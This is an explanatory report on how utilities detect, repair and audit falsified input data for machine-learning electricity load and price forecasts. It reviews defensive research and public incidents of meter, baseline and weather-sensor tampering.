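A utility can check a forecast's input data as it arrives, replace values that look wrong, train the model to depend less on any single input, and keep a record for tracing errors later. Yue's *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (2018) reported that utilities relied solely on general computer security to protect forecasting data and no online tool could detect an attack on that data. Yue led a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory to build one, called AIERCI, with two other national laboratories, two universities and the power company Orange and Rockland Utilities. The federal award was about $2.6 million, according to the Department of Energy's fact sheet *AIERCI* (2021).

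### Impossible values and second opinions

The simplest check rejects impossible values. Demand across a large region is never negative, and the temperature in Zurich does not rise by 20 °C in an hour. But the limits must allow for genuine extremes, including new records. If a region's load has ranged between 12,000 and 34,000 MW, a reading of 3,000 MW fails the check, but a genuine reading of 30,000 MW that an attacker has lowered to 27,000 MW passes. The check barely reduces accuracy on ordinary days because it rejects so few values. The false wind speeds that raised the German wind forecast's error almost ninefold were so close to the genuine ones that such limits would probably have accepted them all. Statistical outlier tests are stricter, but Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) warn in *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting* that a coordinated attack by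 skilled adversaries can make these ineffective too.

A second source of the same data gives a tighter check. The AIERCI tool takes in independent weather data alongside the weather data used for the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that two weather services normally differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. An alarm that goes off in only 1 percent of hours with genuine data would need a threshold of 3.9 °C, and it would catch a false change of 2 °C in one service only about 11 percent of the time. Comparing daily averages works better because random differences partly cancel, while a steady shift does not. If hourly differences were independent, the threshold could be 0.8 °C and the alarm would catch nearly every steady 2 °C shift. Real differences last for hours, for example when one service expects a cold front earlier, so the true gain is smaller.

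A power company's own load records can serve as the second source for temperature. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020) use them to find wrong temperatures in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*. They point out that many power companies buy quality-controlled weather data that may still have many defects, and that many forecasters trust the data completely. In the made-up regression from the first section, each degree above 18 °C adds 300 MW, so a record that is 5 °C too low leaves 1,500 MW of load unexplained. This method can clean a model's training data, but it cannot check tomorrow's temperature forecast because tomorrow's load is not yet known.

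Brookhaven's project also checked load readings against a model. The software predicts each new reading and flags it if the percentage error falls outside a range that it keeps updating from recent errors.

### Rebuilding the readings

An autoencoder can detect a reading that is plausible by itself but doesn't fit with the others. It is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. To pass readings from 109 meters through a layer of ten numbers, the network must learn how the meters vary together, for example when air conditioners run on a hot afternoon. It reproduces a genuine set of readings almost unchanged. If one house's meter reads 5 kW when the other readings suggest 3 kW, the network outputs a value closer to 3 kW. The difference between the reading and the output is the reconstruction error. If it is large, the reading is treated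 as suspect and can be replaced with the network's output.

The Vanderbilt group had found in 2019 that deliberately altered readings could get past a network used to check them. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, made the check harder to predict. They ran it up to 80 times on each hour's data, leaving out a random part each time, and rebuilt the readings that failed often enough. The system did this at three levels of sensitivity, which gave three forecasts. After each hour it compared them with the actual load and gave more weight to the most accurate one.

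They tested it on the same simulated network of 109 homes and businesses, over 216 hours, against an attacker who knew both the forecasting model and the detector. The table shows the forecast's mean squared error at one of the steadier settings.

| Share of meters falsified | No repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.500 |

With genuine data and no repair, the squared error was 0.126. When half the meters gave false readings, the typical error, which is the square root of the squared error, was about 3.2 times its normal size without repair and twice its normal size with repair. At a less suitable setting, with 40 percent of meters giving false readings, repair raised the squared error from 0.921 to 0.994. Zhou and colleagues attribute this kind of harm to false alarms, which make the system overwrite genuine readings. They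 did not report how many readings the system wrongly flagged, or how repair affects a forecast when every meter is genuine. The method also depends on a trustworthy figure for the actual load after each hour.

Brookhaven's method works on a single time series of load records. One test flags suspicious hours, and a load model replaces them with estimates. This makes neighboring false records easier to detect, so the software repeats both steps until it flags no new hours. Yue reported 500 simulated cases with several patterns of false data, grouped by the size of the alterations, apparently measured as a fraction of the true load.

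| Size of alterations | False records missed | Genuine records flagged | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 62.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 10–20% | 30.8% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 20–30% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 30–40% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 40–50% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

The method misses most small alterations, but these also do less damage, which may be why the error after repair stays near 2 percent in every row. Two other tests in the same comparison rarely flagged genuine records but missed 81 and 86 percent of even the largest alterations. Yue does not report the error on unaltered data, so the method's effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

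### Training the model to expect false inputs

Adversarial training prepares a forecasting model for false inputs that get past the checks. The forecaster adds altered copies of past inputs to the training data, each paired with the true outcome. If one copy raises yesterday's load by 5 percent and another lowers it by 5 percent, with the same load today in both, the model learns to rely less on yesterday's load. But yesterday's load helps predict today's, so the forecast becomes less accurate when the data are genuine.

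As part of the Brookhaven project, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2019) proposed ensemble adversarial training in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*. The method varies the size of the alterations from one training example to the next, so that the model prepares for more than one kind of attack. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) published a longer study under the same title, using one zone of the 2012 competition data. They trained a neural network on data from 2004 and 2005 to predict the next day's average load from the past week's hourly loads, then used it to forecast loads in 2006.

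With ordinary training, the network's mean absolute percentage error on genuine data was 7.6 percent. Tang and colleagues decided in advance to accept up to 10 percent on genuine data, and the protected versions they chose had errors of about 9.8 percent. These versions were more accurate than the ordinary network when the false data were far from the truth, even when the pattern of false data differed from the one in training. They were slightly less accurate when the alterations were small or there was no attack. Versions with more protection had errors of 14 to 22 percent on genuine data. Tang and colleagues suggested combining the method with a detector and switching to the protected model only after an alarm.

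Heinrich and colleagues found that wind forecasts lost less accuracy. The table gives the root mean square error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | Genuine wind speeds | Altered wind speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single farms | Ordinary | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| | Adversarial | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| All of Germany | Ordinary | 5.2 | 46.2 |
| | Adversarial | 6.2 | 7.8 |

For Germany, the protected model is about 1 point less accurate than the unprotected model in ordinary hours and about 38 points more accurate in hours under attack. If the cost of an error is proportional to its size, protection is worthwhile only when attacks affect more than about 2.5 percent of hours, or 218 hours a year. Large errors cost far more than proportionally, however, because reserve runs out. If the cost rises with the square of the error, the threshold falls to 47 hours a year. For the single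 farms, the gain under attack is about as small as the loss on ordinary days, so there is little reason to use the protected model.

### Several models instead of one

A utility can also run several forecasting models and combine their results. Taking the median of their forecasts limits the effect of a single one that is far off. Brookhaven National Laboratory's project summary, *Grid Cybersecurity Research*, explains that forecasting methods differ in their sensitivity to corrupted inputs. The laboratory's tool pairs an adversarially trained network with robust regression.

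Combining models gives less protection when they all use the same weather feed than when their data come from different sources. A false temperature in a shared feed changes all the forecasts, and the Swiss tests showed that false temperatures prepared with one model also mislead another.

### Foundation models

Adversarial training requires a model that the utility can retrain, but a growing number of forecasters use models they did not train. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many kinds of data, such as sales, traffic and power demand. The network cuts a series into patches of, for example, 32 time steps and often learns by predicting hidden patches. A user can give it the recent load of a town that was not in its training data and get a forecast without further training. Some newer models also accept weather forecasts and holidays as inputs.

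This appeals to energy companies because a new solar farm or heat pump network has no long history to train on, grid data are often confidential, and a separate model is seldom worth building and updating for a small installation. The models have also become accurate. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with conventional machine learning on 54 energy data sets. Chronos-2, a foundation model used without further training, had the lowest median error, 0.472 on a scale adjusted for the size of each series. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, had an error of 0.611 although it had trained on the full history of each series. The foundation models did best on aggregated series such as national load. An earlier study cited in the paper found that purpose-built models consistently beat foundation models at forecasting prices in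 five European markets, but those foundation models received no additional inputs such as load forecasts.

Foundation models also give an attacker easier access. Anyone can download an open model and study it, and any customer can send inputs to a commercial one and see its forecasts. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, tested three foundation models with an existing attack method that requires only sending inputs and seeing the forecasts. They used data on electricity consumption in northern Illinois and Romania, and on the oil temperature of an electrical transformer in China. False inputs raised the mean absolute error by 16 to 175 percent.

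Their detector, published in December 2025, relies on these models accepting inputs of any length. It makes shorter versions of an input, for example by taking every second reading, and has the model forecast from each. Forecasts from genuine data rise and fall together, since half the readings still show the daily pattern, but forecasts from altered data tend to disagree because the alterations were designed for the whole input. The detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the forecasts falls below a threshold, which the user sets from genuine data alone. It does not change the model, so accepted inputs produce the same forecast as before.

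Across the main tests, the detector missed between 0 and 8.7 percent of the altered inputs. Ma and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 1 percent of genuine inputs, but the detector rejected between 0 and 7.2 percent. Each test had only about 65 to 135 genuine inputs, so a single false alarm could change this rate by as much as 1.5 percentage points. By the researchers' count, about 30 percent of the missed attacks did not make the forecast worse.

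The extra forecasts cost money if the model is commercial. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 requests. Forecasting one series every hour from the full input and four shortened versions would use 3,650 requests a month, so that subscription would cover two series.

### Detection, repair and an audit record together

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a more elaborate system. Six small models each check one kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, or how well the foundation model predicts the most recent readings from earlier ones. A seventh combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the input. The researchers trained all seven together by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct decisions and penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and wasted time.

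The tests used hourly consumption data from US regions, Romania and individual customers, with false inputs from two existing methods. Shi and colleagues also compared ways of combining the six judgements.

| Method of combination | Altered inputs caught | Genuine inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.1% | 10.8% |
| Logistic regression | 91.6% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 94.8% | 3.4% |
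| Reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement over a simple vote came from learning how much to trust each model, and an ordinary neural network did nearly as well as the full system. Results also depended on the foundation model behind the detector. The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on every data set, while some others scored about 0.78. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The anomaly detector that comes with TimeGPT, a commercial foundation model, never scored above 0.32.

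The system tries to repair each input it rejects. It splits the series into a slow trend and four layers of faster variation, then shrinks the fast layers by an amount based on the most similar period in the same customer's past data. If no past period is similar enough, it skips the repair and uses a simple forecast based on recent values. Repair removed 62 percent of the distortion in the rejected inputs. It made the forecast worse in 2.1 percent of repairs, compared with 5.4 percent when the system repaired every rejected input regardless of how well the past data matched.

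The 62 percent reduction still leaves a lot of distortion. Shi and colleagues measure distortion on a scale where replacing the whole input with its average scores 1. The altered Romanian inputs scored 2.5 with one attack method and 9.5 with the other, and repair lowered these scores to 1.6 and 1.8. On average, the repaired series was therefore still further from the truth than a flat line, though a few periods of nearly constant load may have inflated these averages. Repair did bring the forecasts closer to those made from genuine data, by 39 to 89 percent with one foundation model and by 9 to 45 percent with another. The scores before repair also suggest that many of the false inputs were far from subtle, which would make them easier to detect.

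Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit from a standard for substation messages. Speed matters less for load forecasts, which operators update no more often than every few minutes.

The last part of the system is a record of each decision. Every input gets an identification number and a hash, a short code calculated from the data that would come out different if anyone later altered a value. The record also holds the six judgements, any repair, the forecasts before and after it, the resulting market bid and what the operator did. An investigator could use it to trace a bad purchase to a particular meter reading. It would also help against data poisoning, since checking the archived data against the stored hashes would reveal later changes, provided the attacker could not change the hashes as well.

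Shi and colleagues tested an AI agent, Claude Code, that reads equipment logs and looks for signs of an attack. Each warning must cite a log entry, and a person decides how to respond. In 30 days of logs from a simulated grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms in 180 normal periods. Fixed rules found 11 and raised eight false alarms. The agent had a list of the four possible attack types and worked examples from a similar simulated grid, so an unfamiliar attack would probably be harder to find. It caught all seven attacks that sent malicious commands to equipment, but only two of the four that gradually falsified measurements, the type closest to attacks on forecasts.

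### Eighty-eight alarms a year

An operator that makes one forecast an hour makes 8,760 a year. A detector that wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine inputs would raise about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days, and in most years there may be no real attack. At Shi and colleagues' rate of 2.2 percent, it would raise about 193. With a forecast every five minutes, a 1 percent rate means about 1,050 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day.

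The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of inputs that are false, *d* the share of false inputs that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine inputs that it rejects. In the test by Shi and colleagues, half the inputs were false and 97 percent of the alarms were correct. If one input in 1,000 were false, or nearly nine attacks a year, the same detector would raise about 201 alarms a year. Only eight would be real, which would give staff good reason to start ignoring the alarms after a few months.

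Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In one test by Ma and colleagues, a stricter setting cut missed attacks from 8.7 to 2.9 percent but raised false alarms from 1.9 to 5.8 percent. Requiring two checks to agree before rejecting an input is more promising. If each check wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine inputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly reject the same input in one case in 10,000, or about once a year for hourly inputs. Under the same assumption, two checks that each catch 96 percent of attacks would together still catch 92 percent.

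The checks' mistakes are probably related, because unusual demand causes errors in all of them at once. Shivran, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification-Based Load Forecasting Tool for Pandemic Situations*, studied Delhi in April 2021, when a weekend curfew and then a full lockdown reduced demand. They cite studies in which the pandemic changed load by 13 to 30 percent, and Brookhaven's method is designed to flag changes of that size. An attack could also be mistaken for the effect of a lockdown. To address this, they include government orders and the severity of the pandemic in the forecast, so that it accounts for the drop.

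The harm from a false alarm depends on how it is handled. If a person takes five minutes to compare the forecast with another one, 88 alarms a year take about seven hours. If the software replaces the data automatically, a false alarm can erase a genuine heat wave from the data. In Shi and colleagues' tests on rare events, their repair method removed only 29 percent of the distortion, and 9.7 percent of repairs made the forecast worse. The system also left 45 percent of the rejected inputs unrepaired because it found no similar period in the past.

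### Who chooses the attack

The designers of most of these defences chose the attacks used to test them. Tang and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same three patterns of false data, and Heinrich and colleagues used closely related methods to train their model and to attack it. A defence can do well in such a test and still fail against an attacker who studies it first. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered inputs.

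The tests against an informed attacker are few and limited. Zhou and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the forecasting model and the detector, and their repair still left the typical error at twice its normal size when half the meters were false. Ma and colleagues argue that random choices in their detector make it hard to plan against. The detector missed 1 percent in a test with an existing attack that alters only some of the readings, and no more than 1 percent when attackers had full access to the foundation model. But these attacks were aimed at the forecast and not at the detector, so the results show little about attacks designed to defeat it. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, but neither of the two methods in their tests uses that knowledge.

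Almost all the evidence comes from stored or simulated data. The one report of live use is from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which says that a generation and transmission cooperative, a utility that supplies local electricity cooperatives, has adopted its model-based check on load readings and its tools for finding errors in weather data. The laboratory does not name the cooperative or say how many alarms the tools have raised there, how many were false, or whether any came from an attack.

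## Incidents on public record, 2009 to 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which someone manipulated a machine learning load or price forecast in live use. Some incidents partly resemble such an attack. People have falsified meter readings, and probably weather readings too. Companies have lost access to data they needed, and unintentional errors have moved prices and misled control rooms. The cyberattacks that caused blackouts did not involve forecasts.

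### Falsified readings and baselines

In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread power theft. In an alert to the industry that KrebsOnSecurity (2012) later obtained, the FBI called the theft the first known case of criminals compromising smart meters. It believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters for cash. An altered meter typically cut a customer's bill by 50 to 75 percent and otherwise seemed to work normally. The utility's spot check found alterations in about 10 percent of meters, and the FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year.

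The aim was to steal electricity, but false meter readings can also distort a forecast. If 10 percent of meters record 50 to 75 percent too little, and the customers on those meters use as much power as everyone else, total metered consumption is 5 to 7.5 percent too low. For a load of 3,000 MW, a forecast built from customer meter readings would then be 150 to 225 MW too low. A forecast built from readings at power stations and substations would not have this error, because stolen power still passes through them. Comparing those readings with the customer meter total would reveal the theft as unexplained losses. But a utility that uses billing records to check its load history has to make sure that the billing meters are accurate.

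In New England, companies misled the grid operator without altering any meters. ISO New England paid large customers to use less power from the grid at times of peak demand. It calculated the reduction by comparing each customer's actual use with a baseline, a very simple forecast of what the customer would otherwise have used. The baseline was the customer's average load at each hour over an initial period.

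Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, used about 95 MW day and night and normally produced nearly all of it with its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during the five days in July 2007 that set its baseline, and bought replacement power for $120,000. Afterwards it ran the generator as usual and claimed to be reducing its load.

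Suppose a mill that normally buys nothing from the grid buys 35 MW on each of the five days used to set its baseline. Its baseline is then 35 MW, so when it stops buying, it appears to have cut its use by 35 MW. Rumford claimed a reduction of 20 MW. Its baseline stayed the same as long as ISO New England accepted its offer every working day, which almost always happened because the offers were so low. In just over six months, New England's electricity customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never took place.

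Of all the confirmed cases, this one most resembles data poisoning. The meter readings were correct, but the mill had inflated the load they measured, so a forecast calculated from them was wrong for half a year. Robust statistics would not have helped, because the load was inflated in the same way on all five days. Comparing the baseline with the mill's purchases in the months before would probably have revealed the jump.

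The consultant Competitive Energy Services proposed the plan. When Rumford's senior managers repeatedly questioned it, the consultant's managing member, Richard Silkman, assured them it was proper. In August 2013 FERC also penalized the consultant, Silkman and a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The table shows the amounts.

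| Party | Civil penalty | Payments to return |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $10,000,000 | $2,836,419 |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $5,000,000 | $379,016 |
| Competitive Energy Services | $7,500,000 | $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman | $1,250,000 | None |

Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, including only $200,000 of the $10 million penalty. Lincoln settled three years later, also without admitting or denying the allegations (FERC, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*, 2016).

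In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint over suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. The suspected motive was to win bets on Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, which reportedly used that single sensor to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that on 6 April the sensor's reading rose by 4 °C in twelve minutes and passed 22 °C, while other sources showed different figures. The hair dryer in the title comes from an unverified online rumour. One user had bet on more than 21 °C when the consensus was 18 °C, and made almost €30,000.

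A second spike followed on 15 April according to DL News, or on 19 April according to Mealha. Technicians examined the data and inspected the weather station before Météo-France complained to the police, a spokesperson said in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Météo-France told DL News that its complaint rested partly on physical findings about one of its instruments. This is strong evidence of tampering, but the complaint does not prove that it occurred.

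None of these reports connects the spikes with electricity. But the made-up regression in the first section adds 300 MW for each degree above 18 °C, so if it used this sensor alone, a reading of 22 °C instead of 18 °C would raise its forecast by 1,200 MW. If it used hourly averages, a reading 4 °C too high for a quarter of an hour would raise the average by 1 °C and the forecast by only 300 MW. Day-ahead load forecasts are even less exposed, because they use weather forecasts that draw on many stations.

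Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, so it still relied on a single source. A load forecaster can avoid that weakness by using several weather stations.

### Lost access to data

On 29 March 2018 a cyberattack hit Energy Services Group (ESG), a Massachusetts company that handles billing, scheduling and document sharing for gas pipelines, oil companies and electric utilities. ESG had at most 200 employees but more than 300 energy clients that together served over 9 million customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *IBM Vet Leads Company Behind Pipeline System Shut by Attack* (2018).

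*Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat* (Sobczak, 2018) reports that at least five major energy companies cut their digital connections to ESG. One of them, Duke Energy Ohio, which sells electricity and gas, did so to avoid receiving corrupted files. People familiar with the response suspected ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. ESG confirmed the attack but not what kind it was.

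Gas and electricity kept flowing, but some commercial work stopped. Michael Harris, head of a consulting firm, said ESG's clients had been unable to set prices on its platform since the day of the attack, Utility Dive reported. Some Duke customers in Ohio faced late bills. Energy Transfer Partners, a pipeline company, scheduled its gas in-house, and another pipeline operator used other communication channels. ESG said the following Wednesday that its systems were back up. An electricity supplier that buys its load forecasts from a single outside company needs a similar fallback, such as a simple regression it can run itself.

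On 5 March 2019 an attack repeatedly cut contact between the Utah company sPower and a dozen of its wind and solar farms, which had a combined capacity of 500 MW. The interruptions lasted about five minutes each and continued over some 12 hours, according to documents that Sobczak (2019) described in *First-of-a-kind U.S. grid cyberattack hit wind, solar*. The farms kept generating, because wind and solar sites do not stop when their operators lose contact. Experts told Sobczak that the attackers may not have known they were affecting the grid. According to Department of Energy records, it was the first cyberattack confirmed to have caused "interruptions of electrical system operations".

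The latest reading is the most useful input for forecasting the next hour's wind or solar output. A five-minute gap does little harm. Even if solar output were falling steadily from 500 MW to zero over two hours at sunset, a reading five minutes old would be only about 21 MW too high. If contact failed for the whole two hours and the software kept using the last reading, the error would grow to 500 MW. One security analyst told Sobczak that losing contact with wind farms during that summer's Texas heat wave, when demand hit a record, could have caused serious trouble.

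The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 was more destructive. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, reported a month later that attackers had hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms kept producing electricity but lost contact with the local grid operators. The attackers had damaged some of the equipment that linked the farms to the operators, so contact would not return on its own when the attack ended. The attack on the plant failed to interrupt the heat supply.

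Missing data is easier to deal with than false data because users usually notice it at once. sPower's operators knew they had lost contact, and ESG's clients knew they could not set prices, so they could switch to another source or assume a cautious value. A false reading arrives on time, and users have no such warning unless somebody compares it with other data.

### Honest errors

The best-known failure caused by wrong grid data came before the research on false data injection. On 14 August 2003, the state estimator at the operator of the US Midwest grid gave poor results because it had the wrong status for one transmission line. To investigate, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the calculation every five minutes, then corrected the line's status but forgot to switch the trigger back on. A joint US and Canadian task force later found that the operator lacked a reliable picture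 of its grid for most of that afternoon. A blackout then spread to about 50 million people, and the wrong line status was one of several causes. Jia and colleagues found this kind of error the most damaging to prices in their 2012 simulations.

Errors in load data are common enough that forecasters plan for them. Luo and colleagues note that several winners of the two Global Energy Forecasting Competitions looked for outliers and cleaned the data before forecasting. Such errors rarely lead to a public investigation, because reserve capacity usually covers an ordinary forecast error and the forecaster corrects the data afterwards.

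On 23 November 2023 Kinect Energy, a Nordic energy company, mistakenly offered to sell 5,787 MW in Finland in every hour of the following day. This was about half of the country's consumption, and the company did not have the power. The day-ahead auction accepted the offer, and the price fell to −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allows, for part of the day. The result stood, but a seller without the power has to buy it back before delivery, so the real balance of supply and demand was much tighter than it appeared from the auction price.

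The Finnish error is a difficult case for price forecasters because −€500 was the true auction price, so comparing it with the exchange's records would reveal nothing wrong. Weron and Maciejowska's regression uses earlier prices, so a forecaster using it in Finland would have relied on the distorted prices when forecasting 25, 26 and 27 November and 1 December. If the coefficient on the previous day's price were 0.4, a price of −€500 where €80 was normal would lower the next day's forecast by €232. A forecaster who knew about the mistaken bid could replace the distorted prices by hand. Automated software would need a rule for handling prices that are genuine but don't help predict the next day's.

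### Attacks that left forecasts alone

Researchers who study false forecast data, including Luo and colleagues, often cite the attacks on Ukraine's grid. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies, which restored it within hours. On 17 December 2016, another attack cut off 200 MW of load. Both show that attackers have been willing and able to black out customers, but in both cases they cut the supply directly, with immediate effect. An attacker who falsified a load forecast would have to wait a day and hope that the operator did not correct its schedule.

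In March 2020 ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, disclosed an intrusion into its office network, which was not connected to any system that operates the grid. No public account describes any change to ENTSO-E's data. An attacker who could alter the forecasts on its transparency platform would affect many companies at once.

### A claimed attack on a forecasting provider

Song and Wang introduce the load forecasting part of their 2025 paper with two real events. They give a reference for the first, the 2015 attack in Ukraine, but none for the second, a 2018 cyberattack on "a major U.S. load forecasting service provider". If somebody had falsified that provider's forecasts, it would be the first confirmed case of its kind.

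An earlier, vaguer version of the claim appears in *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting theory and practice. Its passage on data integrity attacks lists a "cyberattack on U.S. power grid in 2018" as a major incident related to load forecasting, but does not name the victim either. Luo and colleagues, who include some of the specialists most likely to know of such an attack, do not mention it in their 2022 paper, which names only the attack in Ukraine and refers readers to a 2021 paper by Hong and Hofmann for several others.

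The attack on ESG is the closest public match, but this identification is a guess. The year fits, and SiliconANGLE's *Pipeline companies taken offline after hack targets their supplier* (2018) reports that ESG's systems were said to track energy demand. A company that does this for hundreds of energy firms could reasonably be called a load forecasting provider, though the news reports describe ESG as a provider of billing, scheduling and pricing services. The vaguer phrase in the 2020 review might instead refer to the hacking campaign against energy companies that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI attributed to Russia in March 2018.

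If Song and Wang did mean ESG, their example does not fit the kind of attack they study. They cite it in a discussion of manipulated data, but the public reports describe clients who could not use the company's services and do not mention a false forecast. Their claim remains unconfirmed and is weak evidence that anyone has manipulated a forecast.

### Why a real case might stay hidden

Energy companies have often kept incidents out of public view. Robert Former, a security engineer at the meter maker Itron, told KrebsOnSecurity that when organizations have such incidents, "the first reaction is to cover it up". The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the US and Canadian grids, published an account of the sPower attack six months later without naming the company. Sobczak identified the company only through a freedom of information request, almost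 eight months after the attack. The Department of Energy offered to investigate, but the company gave it no further data. The FBI sent its alert about Puerto Rico to selected industry staff and police in May 2010, and the alert became public only because somebody passed it to a journalist two years later. FERC investigated Rumford privately for more than four years before publishing its allegations.

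Reporting rules do not remove this problem. A company can report only what it has noticed, and much of what it reports remains confidential.

Private companies have even less reason to disclose a manipulated price forecast. A battery owner who lost money for a week because of altered inputs might blame the model or the weather. Even if the owner found the cause, disclosing it would show competitors and customers that the company's systems were vulnerable.

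The lack of publicly known attacks is weaker evidence that attacks are rare if few attacks become public. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 large operators have each used learned forecasts for ten years, with a 0.6 percent chance of an attack on each operator in any year. There would have been three attacks on average, and the chance of none would be about 5 percent. If every attack became public, a clean record would therefore make rates above 0.6 percent unlikely. If only one attack in ten became public, the same record would make only rates above 6 percent unlikely. At 6 percent, there would be an average of three attacks a year among the 50 operators, and in most years none would become public.

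An operator may also fail to notice an attack. If its daily average forecast error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percent, the forecast will be at least 3 percent too low on about 24 days a year by chance alone. One more day on which false data made it 3 percent too low would look like the others. According to Yue, utilities in 2018 still had no automatic way to distinguish such an attack from ordinary forecast error.

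Large or repeated errors are harder to overlook. False temperatures made some of the Swiss load forecasts more than 10 percent wrong on average, or over five standard deviations in this example. Many operators publish both forecast and actual load, so outsiders would notice an error of that size, though not its cause. A forecast 1 percent lower than usual every day for 100 days would also stand out, because the average of 100 independent daily errors normally varies by about 0.2 percent. The forecaster might still attribute it to growth in demand and refit the model without looking for false data.

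The public record is fairly good evidence that no attack on a load forecast has caused widespread loss of supply, because such an event would lead to an official inquiry, and investigators would ask why the operator had scheduled too few plants. The record is weak evidence against small or brief manipulation of load forecasts, and hardly any evidence against manipulation of price forecasts inside private companies.

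Somebody profited in each case of falsified readings or baselines that came to light. The Puerto Rican utility was losing revenue, ISO New England's market monitors referred the suspicious demand response payments to FERC, and the temperature spikes in Paris coincided with winning bets. Anyone who distorted a forecast to trade on the result would also leave trades for market monitors to examine. If an attacker only wanted to cause damage, the operator would have to find the false data without that financial evidence.

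## How operators check forecasts before using them

If nobody visibly profits from a false forecast, the operator has to notice it through ordinary checks. Forecasters built most of those checks to catch poor weather forecasts, software faults and unusual demand, but some would also catch falsified data.

In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published a white paper on machine learning in grid operations. It includes a survey of 47 people on how far different uses had advanced, on a scale from 0 to 5. Load forecasting came first with an average of 2.83, while price forecasting averaged 1.49. Grid operators have little need to forecast prices, which probably explains the gap. With only 47 answers, the order of the uses is more reliable than the exact averages.

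### What NERC recommends

The NERC white paper recommends that operators know where their data comes from, check its quality, control changes to models, train the staff who use them, and leave the final decision to a person. The paper is guidance, so operators are not required to follow it.

A record's provenance is its origin and the changes made to it. Tracking it matters because operators alter load records for good reasons. In a shortage, ISO New England may lower the voltage slightly so that customers use less power. Its forecasters then add the missing demand back to the load history, according to ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a procedure valid until December 2025. For one type of voltage reduction, they add 1 percent in the first hour and half a percent in the second, which is 200 MW and then 100 MW on a load of 20,000 MW. Someone who later finds a record 200 MW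 above the meter reading needs to know whether a forecaster raised it.

MISO, which runs the grid in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, asks for similar information in long-term planning. Companies that send it forecasts of their seasonal peak load should name their data sources and describe any adjustments to the data. MISO checks a random sample. In one round, the companies it reviewed accounted for 52.4 percent of the expected summer peak (MISO, 2024).

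*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the mid-Atlantic operator PJM set up a team to oversee its data and opened an online academy that teaches general data skills. More than 333 employees have spent nearly 4,000 hours in the academy, or about 12 hours each. Walter and colleagues consider it important to notice when data begin to depart from past patterns, a skill that would also help staff find false data.

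NERC's paper also has a chapter on cybersecurity. PJM's cybersecurity precautions are mostly the usual ones: installing software updates, separating networks, controlling access to AI systems, and avoiding outside services that cannot protect confidential data. Walter and colleagues also warn about data poisoning, but they list it among business risks, "beyond cybersecurity". That could affect who looks for it, because security staff can protect the archive from intruders, but a forecaster is more likely to notice if the loads recorded for last July are too low for the weather.

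### Preparing a forecast in New England

Under ISO New England's unusually detailed procedure, a forecaster publishes a load forecast for the current day and the next six by 5:30 every morning, and a second version by 9:30.

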